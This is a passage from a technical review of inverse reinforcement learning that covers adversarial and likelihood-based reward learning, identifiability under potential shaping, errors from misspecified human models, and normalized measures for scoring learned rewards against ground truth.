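The third step trains the policy to maximize its expected return plus its entropy. For any q, this sum equals ln Z − KL(q‖P), where P is the model's distribution, so improving the policy brings q closer to P. The policy doesn't need to be optimal, because the importance weights correct for the remaining difference.

When batches were small, the estimated objective often became unbounded, as in the example when the sample misses A. Finn and colleagues prevented this by adding the demonstrations to the sample. Because the density of human demonstrations is unknown, they approximated it with a Gaussian. They also tested whether the importance weights matter, using 40 demonstrations from known distributions. With the weights, the method came close to both the true average motion and its spread. Without them, it found a similar average but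 greatly overestimated the spread.

They then tested the method on a PR2 robot. People gave the demonstrations by guiding its arm by hand. With the new method, the robot placed a dish in a rack every time, while with relative entropy IRL, an earlier method with a fixed q, it never did. When the robot poured almonds from one cup into another, 84.7% of them landed in the target cup, compared with 10% for the earlier method.

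Guided cost learning can fit a reward on a real arm without a model of its dynamics, using roughly 100 to 200 sampled motions per task. But the samples concentrate on what the current policy does, so the reward is reliable mainly near that behavior. A new pouring policy trained using only the finished reward scored 34%, compared with 84.7% for the policy learned alongside the reward. For difficult tasks, the paper suggests keeping the original policy and discarding the reward. This is sensible if the goal is only to perform the demonstrated task, but it gives up the main reason for learning a reward instead of cloning the behavior.

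### Neural network rewards

The reward in these experiments was a neural network. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown how to train one on small grids, where the software can compute expected state visits without sampling. For each state, they subtracted the expected number of visits from the demonstrated number. The difference shows whether the reward there should rise or fall, and backpropagation uses it to update the network's weights.

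The almond task needed a network, since a reward without hidden layers never succeeded. But the likelihood is no longer concave in the network's weights, so two runs that start from different random weights can end with different rewards, and neither is necessarily the best fit. A more flexible reward also leaves more ways to explain the same demonstrations.

Researchers therefore add assumptions to narrow the choice of reward. Finn and colleagues penalized rewards that change abruptly along a trajectory and rewards that don't rise steadily during a demonstration. Without the first penalty, the simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. The second penalty makes sense for reaching a target, but would be a strange assumption for carrying coffee past a laptop.

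*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gets the extra information from language. In its experiments, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug, and 19 numbers describe each state. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of these numbers matter. Training then penalizes the reward if it changes when any of the other numbers change. The method outperformed earlier language-based methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. It still depends on the language model choosing the right numbers, although a wrong choice does less harm under a penalty than it would if the numbers judged irrelevant were deleted.

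### Adversarial versions

A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce samples that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real data. In inverse reinforcement learning, the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real data. Suppose the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a trajectory is a demonstration has the form

D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ))

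where π(τ) is the policy's probability of producing τ. Training the discriminator then amounts to updating a reward f, and training the policy amounts to improving q. Nobody has to calculate Z separately.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this approach worked badly on whole trajectories. In a task where a simulated four-legged "ant" runs, the approach scored 461 from 50 demonstrations, against 1,538 for the expert. Their own method, AIRL, evaluates one state and action at a time, replacing π(τ) with π(a|s). It scored 1,239 from the same demonstrations.

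The simplest form of AIRL doesn't learn a very useful reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can't distinguish between them, so D = ½ everywhere. This requires exp(f(s, a)) = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This reward favors the actions the expert would have taken in each state, even if the environment has since changed, for example because a wall was moved. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method, has an unstructured discriminator that also ends at ½ everywhere, so it yields a policy but no reward.

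To separate the goal from the habits, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms are potential shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to the reward without changing the optimal policy. They are meant to absorb everything specific to the training environment and leave the true reward in g. Fu and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant if actions have predictable results, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment satisfies a condition called decomposability.

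Gleave and Toyer show that this last condition can easily fail. On a checkerboard grid, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other color, so no cell leads to both a white and a black cell. The condition therefore fails unless the agent also has an action for staying put. They could not determine whether the standard robot benchmarks satisfy the condition, and they note that the theory doesn't prove that training converges.

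The split helped in practice. After the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs, a new policy trained on g scored 130, while policies from the trajectory-based method and GAIL scored below zero. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316. But on another running task, where nothing changed between training and testing, restricting the reward to states reduced AIRL's return from 1,840 to 892.

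### Smaller steps for the reward

Adversarial training is often unstable because the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, return to maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations directly, but limit how much the reward can change in one update. They prove that the likelihood then never decreases if the policy is exactly optimal for each successive reward and the number of actions is finite.

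The step size in the theorem is too small to be useful, so the practical algorithm, PIRO, uses an adjustable penalty on changes to the reward instead. PIRO also improves the policy only approximately, and the benchmarks have continuous actions, so the proof motivates the algorithm but doesn't cover these results. The table shows average returns under the true reward over five runs. ML-IRL is an earlier likelihood method that doesn't limit changes to the reward.

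| Task | Expert | AIRL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 991 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 281 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 14 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 2,251 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Large ant maze | 11.5 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | −594 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO matches the expert on most of the running tasks, but GAIL does better on Hopper, scoring 3,536, and no method comes close to the expert on the pen task. On the running tasks, PIRO improves on ML-IRL much less than it improves on AIRL. AIRL might have done better with more data, since every task except the pen task provided only one expert trajectory. PIRO is also slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 5 to 8 for AIRL.

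These returns belong to policies that trained alongside the reward, so they don't measure the quality of the reward by itself. Chen and colleagues offer some separate evidence. On a 7 by 7 grid, the learned reward closely resembled the true one. In a simulated moon landing, a reward learned in still air usually produced a successful policy after they added wind.

### A fixed set of paths

Researchers who study how people teach robots often use a simpler method, generating a set of trajectories in advance and using it in place of all possible trajectories. For the coffee task, Merker and colleagues took the shortest path between a random start and goal and smoothly perturbed it, producing ten paths for each of 5,000 pairs. Hwang and colleagues made five for each start and goal by adding noise to the joint angles. For driving, *HAD-Gen* (2025) similarly approximates Z with a limited number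 of generated trajectories that begin in the same state as the human driver's.

Using a fixed set of paths is fast, and with a linear reward it makes the estimated problem convex again, a property the deep methods lost. Comparisons between participants are also fairer, because everyone's demonstrations are measured against the same alternatives. But the fitted model now describes a choice among the paths in the set, which requires several assumptions about the demonstrations.

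One condition is that the set includes the good alternatives the person could have chosen. Suppose 5% of perturbed paths keep well clear of the laptop. A sample of ten paths will include none of them about 60% of the time, and a sample of five about 77% of the time. The fit then has the same problem as the fit to the sample without A.

The demonstrated features must lie within the range that the set of paths covers. If every path in the set passes within 40 cm of the laptop and the person keeps 60 cm away, no finite weights can make the model's average distance match the person's, and the laptop's weight keeps growing in magnitude during fitting. Perturbing the joints can move and tilt the cup at the same time. If distance and tilt always change together in the set, the fit can't determine which of them the person cared about.

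Less obviously, the estimate also depends on how often the generator produces each kind of path. Suppose it produces A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each, while the person still demonstrates them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Dividing by q(τ) recovers the original weights of 1.79 and 1.10. If the software instead counts every generated path equally, the first weight becomes ln(0.75) ≈ −0.29 and the second stays at 1.10. A now ranks last, although it was the person's most common choice, because the person chose it less often than the generator produced it.

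Snoswell and colleagues show that MaxEnt IRL and relative entropy IRL both find the distribution that matches the demonstrated features while staying as close as possible to a reference distribution. The two methods differ only in the reference. Counting generated paths equally makes the generator's distribution the reference, which amounts to assuming that a person with no preferences would move the arm along slightly wobbly shortest paths. This may well be more realistic than assuming they would move it at random, but the learned weights then measure preferences relative to that default behavior.

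*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) treats choosing a representative set of non-optimal trajectories as a key challenge, and proposes a way to generate and weight them. The difficulty is easy to miss in simulation, where a simulated demonstrator can pick its demonstrations from the same set, which guarantees that the set contains them. A person guiding a robot arm by hand can take a path unlike anything in the set.

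## Why the fitted reward can differ from the true one

Even with unlimited demonstrations and an exact partition function, the fitted reward can differ from the one the person was acting on. Several rewards may predict exactly the same behavior, so the demonstrations can't be used to distinguish them. The model may also be wrong about how people turn preferences into actions, in which case a wrong reward can fit the demonstrations better than the true one.

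### Potential shaping

The best-known way to change a reward without changing behavior is potential shaping, which AIRL uses in its h terms. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward for each step with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential that one step adds for arriving in a state cancels against the potential that the next step subtracts for leaving it. Over an endless trajectory, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state. Every trajectory from that state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. (For trajectories of a fixed length, the potential must also be the same at every possible end state.)

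Suppose an arm is either far from a laptop or near it, and at each step it can stay or move to the other position. The true reward is 1 for each step that begins far away and 0 for each step that begins nearby. With γ = 0.9, Φ(far) = 20 and Φ(near) = 0, shaping gives:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Far, stay | 1 | −1 |
| Far, move near | 1 | −19 |
| Near, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Near, move far | 0 | 18 |

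Under both rewards, the best policy is to move away from the laptop and stay there, and the better action beats the other by 0.9 in both states. But the shaped reward for staying put is −1 when far from the laptop and 0 when near it, so someone who compared those values would conclude that the person likes having coffee next to the laptop.

### What a noisy policy reveals

A perfectly rational person's choices show us only which action is best in each state. If the person chooses noisily, we can also infer how much better one action is than another from the ratio of their probabilities.

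Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much more. Their person maximizes expected return plus λ times the entropy of each choice, which is the causal entropy model with an adjustable amount of noise. They assume that we know this person's policy perfectly, along with λ, γ and the effects of every action. Now choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward leads to the observed policy and has v as its value function:

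f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The behavior determines the first term but not v. Setting v to zero gives the log-probability reward that the simplest form of AIRL learns. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add to one, so n remain free. The laptop example has four unknown rewards. The policy supplies two numbers, and the other two are the potentials of the two states.

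More demonstrations in the same environment don't help, since the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy. Demonstrations in a second environment can help, because each environment leaves its own family of candidate rewards and the true reward has to belong to both. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, determine the reward up to an added constant if they differ enough in how actions affect the future. In the laptop example, observing the same preferences under discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 is enough. But if the two settings are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. Changing a person's discount factor is also hard, so for a robot arm it would be more practical to add an obstacle or lock a joint.

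A deadline can also help identify the reward, because people choose differently as time runs out. Suppose actions have predictable results and we know the reward for the final state. The reward is then determined up to a constant if the person can stay put at the start, can reach every state within d steps, and has at least d + 1 steps. But this requires knowing a separate policy for each time step, and estimating those policies takes many more demonstrations.

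Assuming that the reward depends only on the state also helps in some cases, but not all. On the checkerboard grid that causes problems for AIRL, with γ = 0.9, we can add 9 to the reward of every white cell and subtract 10 from the reward of every black one. The agent alternates between colors whatever it does, so this change never affects which action it chooses.

A short list of features removes most of this freedom, because four reward weights can't express most potentials. That is why the coffee task usually has a single best fit. But the researcher's choice of features, not the data, has then ruled out the other rewards. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of those features, more demonstrations will make the estimated weights more precise but won't correct the error.

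Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works out which rewards remain possible under each of the commonly used demonstrator models. The results hold for any algorithm built on these models. If the person is perfectly rational, every reward that makes the same actions best remains possible. If the person is Boltzmann-rational or maximizes causal entropy, the possible rewards differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, the person would behave the same way whether an action always earned 1 or earned 2 half the time and 0 otherwise.

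### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity in the reward matters little if the robot will work in the same environment with the same discount factor, because all the rewards consistent with a noisy policy have the same best policy. Changing the discount factor can lead to badly wrong behavior. Under the shaped laptop reward with γ = 0.99, staying far away earns −1 per step, for a discounted total of −100, while moving near earns −19 once and 0 afterward. The arm would settle next to the laptop, although the true reward still favors staying away.

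When the dynamics change, the effect of potential shaping depends on how the software stores the reward. If the reward depends on the next state, shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment with the same discount factor, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. But the formula for f(s, a) averages over the next states of the old environment. Suppose a new obstacle prevents the arm from moving away once it is near the laptop. The "move" action there still earns 18, even though the arm stays in place. The best policy under f is now to approach the laptop and push against the obstacle forever, which is worth 180 from then on.

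Anyone who wants to reuse a reward must therefore pick one of the candidates. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track before a car drives on city streets, in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method assumes that the true reward is the same in both places and chooses a candidate by *normalization*, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

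In the laptop example, we could fix the reward for moving at zero. The reward for staying is then 0.47 when far and −0.47 when near, which leads to the right behavior both with γ = 0.99 and with the obstacle. But if a new arm has its controls reversed, so that "stay" moves it and "move" keeps it still, the best policy under this reward is to approach the laptop, collecting 0.47, and then remain there. A normalization is an assumption about what the person wants, and the original demonstrations cannot show that it is false.

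Once the normalization is fixed, the remaining problem is statistical. The obvious approach estimates the reward in the first environment and then finds the best policy for it in the second, so any error in the reward carries over directly. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. They prove that this removes the leading effect of errors in the first environment's value equation, although errors from limited data in both environments remain. The two approaches give the same answer with unlimited data, and experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. The joint method is useful if the normalization is right, but it doesn't test whether the normalization is right.

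General guarantees for changed dynamics are weak. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a bound by Viano and colleagues on how much return the learned policy loses when the demonstrations come from an environment with different dynamics. The bound is

2γ max|r| / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference in transition probabilities)

where max|r| is the largest reward in absolute value, and the difference is in total variation, the most by which the probability of any set of next states can change. With γ = 0.99, a difference of about 1% already makes the bound as large as the worst loss possible.

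### A best fit that fails the task

Zhou and Li also construct a small example in which the best-fitting MaxEnt reward leads to failure in the environment where it was learned. The only real decision is at the start. Action 1 leads to the goal state without passing through a second state, here called the checkpoint. Action 2 leads to the checkpoint, where each step has a 1/5 chance of reaching the goal, a 1/5 chance of staying at the checkpoint, and a 3/5 chance of missing the goal. After action 2, the probability of reaching the goal in time is 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 = 0.248.

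The task is to visit each of the two states with a probability of at least 0.5 within five steps. Zhou and Li (2023) state it in full in *PAGAR*, an earlier version of the paper. A successful policy has to choose action 2 between 50% and 66% of the time.

Each candidate reward gives the checkpoint a weight of ω and the goal a weight of 1 − ω, with ω between 0 and 1. For the demonstrations in the example, the MaxEnt fit gives ω = 1, so the goal has zero weight. The best policy under this reward always takes action 2, so it reaches the goal with probability below 0.25.

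MaxEnt is only partly responsible for the failure in this example, because no other choice of ω would have been much better. Expected return is linear in the probability of action 2, so for any ω, the best policy is to always take action 2 or never take it, unless every probability gives the same return. Both extremes fail the task. More demonstrations can't fix this part of the problem, because the task requires a mixture and the policy maximizes a single reward.

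As a remedy, Zhou and Li keep every reward that fits the demonstrations reasonably well and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the return a policy loses compared with the best policy for a given reward. Suppose we keep every ω, and let p be the probability of action 2. The policy loses about 1.25(1 − p) if only the checkpoint counts and about 0.75p if only the goal counts. The worst-case loss is smallest where these are equal, at p ≈ 0.62, and the resulting policy succeeds. They report success whenever the minimum acceptable fit is below 1.1, on a scale where the best fit scores about 2.8.

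This is a sensible way to hedge, but it works here because the compromise between the two features happens to resemble the task. The paper's guarantees don't cover this example, because they require at least one candidate reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one, and no value of ω produces such a reward.

### Separating values from biases

So far, we have assumed that the model of the person is correct. The problem becomes much harder if we don't know how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a *planner* that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. We observe only the policy, and we want to recover the reward.

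For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that would produce that policy from that reward. Suppose someone always carries a cup well clear of a laptop. They might want to protect the laptop and be good at it. They might have no preferences and carry the cup that way out of habit. Or they might want to ruin the laptop but always do the opposite of what would achieve their aim. All three explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so neither more demonstrations nor new environments can rule any of them out. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy a robot chooses will have at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward compatible with the demonstrations.

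The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that this doesn't help, in two steps:

1. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Given the policy, a very short program can add "the reward is always zero, and the planner produces this policy regardless". Another can add "the reward is 1 for whatever the person does, and the planner maximizes immediate reward".
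2. Any explanation has an opposite of nearly the same length. To get it, reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it.

They then argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate compared with wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgments, so the policy alone doesn't settle these details.

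This last part is a conjecture and the easiest to dispute. If a person's behavior comes from a reward and a biased planner, the shortest program for the behavior might contain both. An absurd explanation would then have to include that program too, and would be no shorter than the true explanation. But this reply only makes the two explanations equally simple, so a preference for simplicity still can't choose between them. It also doesn't address the second step, because the reversed reward is still about as simple as the true one.

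A more practical objection is that people judge each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number will be enough. The Boltzmann model is one of them. The result therefore shows that inverse reinforcement learning always depends on an assumption that the demonstrations can't justify, not that it is hopeless. It doesn't establish how much damage a slightly wrong assumption does.

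### How much error the model tolerates

Skalse, drawing on two papers with Abate, gives exact conditions for how far a person's policy can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong. The conditions depend on how the reward will be used. If it only has to give the correct optimal policy in the same environment, the action-by-action Boltzmann model works for anyone whose most frequent action in each state is the best one, because the fitted reward always makes the most frequent action best. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, this model can be wrong only about the rationality coefficient β, which just rescales the reward. A model that assumes perfect rationality fails if the person makes any mistake, since a suboptimal action either has no explanation under the model or makes a worse action look best.

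MaxEnt IRL can rank routes wrongly in cases where the action-by-action model would not. Suppose one road leads straight to a destination and another leads to a junction with five equally good routes, each slightly better than the direct road. A driver who chooses one road at a time takes the second road 60% of the time and then picks evenly among the five routes, so each of them gets 12% of trips and the direct road gets 40%. The MaxEnt fit gives the direct road a return ln(0.40/0.12) ≈ 1.20 higher than each of the others, although it is the worst route.

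Impatience can cause larger errors. Suppose someone can collect a reward of 1 immediately or continue for five steps to a goal worth 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.7, the goal is worth 0.50 to them now, so they usually take the 1. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 would conclude that the goal is worth less than 1/0.95⁵ ≈ 1.29. Further demonstrations would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

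In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations of randomly generated problems and a driving task that assuming Boltzmann rationality when the demonstrator had some other bias made the inferred reward far worse. In many cases it was enough to assume the right type of bias, even if its assumed strength was wrong. Assuming the wrong kind of myopia also gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. This is encouraging because psychologists know a lot about which biases people have, but much less about how strong each one is in a particular person.

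Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of human behavior still produces a badly wrong reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as we like in every state, and whose most likely actions are those in the demonstrations. Even so, the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters.

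In one example, a person chooses a single number between 0 and 1, and the parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more reward. If the only demonstration is 0.9, fitting the Boltzmann model gives a θ close to 1. But a person could behave exactly as the model describes, except that when θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times as likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, their overall behavior barely differs from the model, but their choice of 0.9 is strong evidence that θ is close to 0.

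Nobody behaves like this, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the data. They prove a much more reassuring result for models that are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. In that case,

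expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is an average over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the likelihood curves. If c = 1 and the divergence is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.1. The bound is proportional to the divergence, so improving the model of the person lowers it, but collecting more demonstrations under the same model would not.

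The theorem assumes that the demonstrations determine a unique reward, so it sets aside the ambiguity that shaping causes. It also assumes log-concavity, which some simple navigation problems violate. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that specific biases produce, but these bounds can be too large to be useful. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true γ of 0.9, the bound is 720. Finally, the theorem concerns error in the reward parameters rather than in performance, because some new environment can always magnify a small difference between two rewards.

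Their experimental results are more encouraging than these bounds. On three small grids, they simulated people who were impatient or who underestimated how often the agent would slip in a random direction. In a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In every case, small differences from the assumed model led to small errors in the learned reward.

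The researchers also collected landings from ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. An observer who assumed these players were experts would infer the wrong position for the landing pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, and as they gradually changed the assumed model from a near-optimal player to this imitation, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This is good evidence that the worst case is rare, but it comes from one game with a single unknown number. The improved models also moved directly toward the right answer, while real improvements in psychology may be less direct.

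### Options the person never considered

A model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

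The test used four grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best path from one set of options, and the software inferred a reward by assuming the person had chosen from a different set. Regret here is the true return lost compared with inference from the correct set, so it is negative when assuming the wrong set happens to help.

| Did the person have the best option? | Errors in the assumed set | Average regret |
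|---|---|---|
| Yes | Options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Extra options | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors did no harm. The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the person's set with the assumed set turns one kind of error into the other. The cancellation depends on each swap being equally likely, which is true of randomly generated sets but probably not of people's sets. A few extreme cases account for much of the average in the last row, where the largest regret was 24.7.

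In the worst cases, the fitted reward is the opposite of the true one. Suppose the person has only two paths available, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the software assumes the choice was between this path and several shorter ones with even less lava, the person seems to have chosen the worst path on purpose, so the fitted reward favors lava and long journeys.

A fifth grid tested a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, as most people would, but the software assumed they had also considered and rejected a path that avoids the lava without ever reaching the goal. Including this one extra path caused a regret of 0.67.

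A fixed set of generated paths can also include paths that the person could not have demonstrated. Someone pushing a heavy robot arm may be unable to hold the cup perfectly level, while many of the generated paths keep it perfectly level. The fit would then underestimate how much the person cares about spills.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that demonstrators had too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But extra options can still reverse a conclusion. In the earlier example, including trajectory D made the second feature count as bad. If the demonstrators never knew that D was possible, that conclusion is wrong, and even ten thousand demonstrations in the same proportions wouldn't correct it.

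## How a learned reward is scored against the ground truth

Because a reward can fit the demonstrations well and still be wrong, researchers also score it against the ground truth when they have one. In the coffee task, Merker and colleagues let the fitted reward choose its top k = 20 trajectories from the test pool of 10,000, and normalize their average ground-truth return by the pool's range. The natural way to write this is

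score = (G_chosen − G_min) / (G_max − G_min)

where G_chosen is the average true return of the k chosen trajectories, and G_min and G_max are the lowest and highest true returns in the pool. This is known as *min-max* normalization.

The paper doesn't say whether the researchers subtract G_min before dividing, and it links to no code that would settle the question. If they don't, every score is higher by G_min/(G_max − G_min), which could be large or zero. The axes of their plots are marked from 0.5 to 0.9, as expected if they subtract the minimum, but also if they don't and the lowest return is near zero. The difference between two scores on the same pool is the same either way, because the extra term cancels. Their user study reports changes in the score, so this doubt doesn't affect it.

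### A pool of ten trajectories

Suppose the pool contains only ten trajectories, with true returns of

0, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 65, 80

and k = 2. The learned reward ranks the trajectories worth 65 and 60 highest. Their average is 62.5 and the range is 80, so the score is 62.5/80 = 0.78.

Choosing two trajectories at random would give an average of 50, the mean of the pool, and a score of 0.63, so a useless learned reward wouldn't score zero. Even the worst possible choice, 0 and 40, would score 0.25. The true reward would choose 80 and 65, which average 72.5 and score 0.91. No reward can score 1, because that requires an average of 80, and the rule requires two trajectories when only one in the pool is worth 80.

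It is more informative to measure from chance to the ceiling:

(62.5 − 50) / (72.5 − 50) = 0.56

The learned reward achieved 56% of the possible improvement over random choice. On this scale, random choice averages 0, a perfect reward scores 1, and a reward worse than chance scores below 0, down to −1.33 for the worst choice in this pool.

The score from choosing at random also varies. There are 45 ways to choose two trajectories from ten, and eight of them average at least 62.5. A random choice would therefore do at least as well as this learned reward about 18% of the time, so a single result like this is weak evidence that the learned reward is better than chance.

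The score also depends on k. With k = 1, the highest possible score is exactly one, but the result depends entirely on which trajectory the learned reward ranks first. A trajectory worth 65 gives 0.81, and one worth 60 gives 0.75. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to any single trajectory, but it lowers the highest possible score and brings every reward's score closer to that of random selection. With k = 10, the selection is the whole pool, so every reward scores 0.63.

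Twenty trajectories out of 10,000 is a much smaller share than two out of ten, so one might expect the ceiling to be close to one. It depends on how thinly the best trajectories are spread. If the true returns followed a normal distribution, the best and worst of 10,000 would typically lie about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean, while the best 20 would average about 3.17 above it. The ceiling would then be

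(3.17 + 3.85) / 7.70 ≈ 0.91

and random choice would score about 0.50, give or take 0.03. Real pools needn't have this shape. But if the coffee pool were anything like it, a score of 0.9 would be nearly perfect and a score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Merker and colleagues report neither level. They do include an "Oracle" condition in the simulations, but this means that the robot asks about the features that really were neglected, not that it uses the true reward. A reward fitted in that condition can still fall short of the ceiling.

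Merker and colleagues also use k = 20 for a simpler task, in which an agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid while avoiding an obstacle. That test pool has 6,000 trajectories, so the top 20 are a slightly larger share of it. On such a small grid, many paths probably have the same learned return, so the score may depend on how the software breaks ties. In the extreme case of an all-zero reward, every trajectory ties. If the software breaks ties at random, this reward scores at chance on average, but if it takes the first 20 trajectories in the file, the score depends on the file's order.

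### What normalization is for

Rewards have no natural unit. Multiplying every return by ten or adding 100 to each leaves all preferences between trajectories unchanged. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) point out that a threshold in raw reward units is therefore uninterpretable. To decide when it has seen enough demonstrations, their robot needs a person to specify how much loss is acceptable. That person can reasonably ask for a loss of at most 5%, but can't interpret a limit of 17.5 points without more information.

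(Adding a constant to the reward of every *state* is harmless only if all trajectories are equally long, as the 21-state coffee trajectories are. Otherwise it favors longer or shorter trajectories, which is a real change in preferences.)

A temperature scale has the same problem, and we solve it by choosing two reference points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. One reference point fixes the zero and the distance between the two fixes the size of a unit. For rewards, the usual candidates are these:

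- With the pool's worst and best trajectories, the score is a position within the pool's range. It depends heavily on the extremes. If we delete the trajectory worth 0, the same choice of 65 and 60 scores 0.56 instead of 0.78.
- With random choice and the best trajectory, it is the share of the possible gain over random behavior.
- With the demonstrator's own return as the upper point, it shows how the robot compares with the person. A result above one is then possible, and not very surprising, because a Boltzmann-rational person sometimes chooses badly and a robot maximizing the same reward doesn't have to.

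None of these is right for every purpose. A company replacing a working system might care most about the old system's performance, and Trinh and colleagues offer a second criterion, the percentage improvement over a given baseline policy. But a percentage is hard to interpret unless we know what 0% and 100% mean.

### Regret and its relatives

Researchers have used many other measures of this kind, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review those common in human-robot interaction. The simplest is the *returned reward*, the true return of the trajectory that the learned reward selects. *Relative reward* divides this by the true return of the best trajectory. *Relative regret* is one minus the relative reward, and *absolute regret* is the true return of the best trajectory minus that of the selected one.

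Relative reward divides a return by the best trajectory's return, its only reference point, so the score depends on where zero falls on the return scale. In the pool of ten, it equals the min-max score, 62.5/80 = 0.78, only because the worst trajectory has a return of zero. Adding 100 to every return raises relative reward to 162.5/180 = 0.90 without changing the robot's behavior. Subtracting 70 instead lowers it to −7.5/10 = −0.75.

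Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that the ratio must be inverted when rewards are negative, and that some normalization is needed when they can have either sign. In one of their examples, a robot moving at constant speed should take a short path without jerky turns, so both features are costs. The user weights the two equally, while the estimated weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The best path has a true return of −5.84 and the path chosen with the estimated weights has −6.36, which gives a relative reward of 5.84/6.36 = 0.92. This number is hard to interpret without knowing what other paths return. It is excellent if a careless path would have returned −20, but poor if almost every sensible path returns between −5.8 and −6.5.

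The *expected value difference* applies the idea of absolute regret to policies. Write V for the expected return of a policy under the true reward. Then

EVD = V(best policy) − V(learned policy)

Trinh and colleagues note that this is the typical measure of policy loss in earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning. To make it interpretable, they divide by the same difference for a policy that chooses every action uniformly at random:

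nEVD = [V(best) − V(learned)] / [V(best) − V(random)]

This is the fraction lost, so lower is better. It is zero when the learned policy is as good as the best one and one when it is only as good as random. It can exceed one because a policy can be worse than random.

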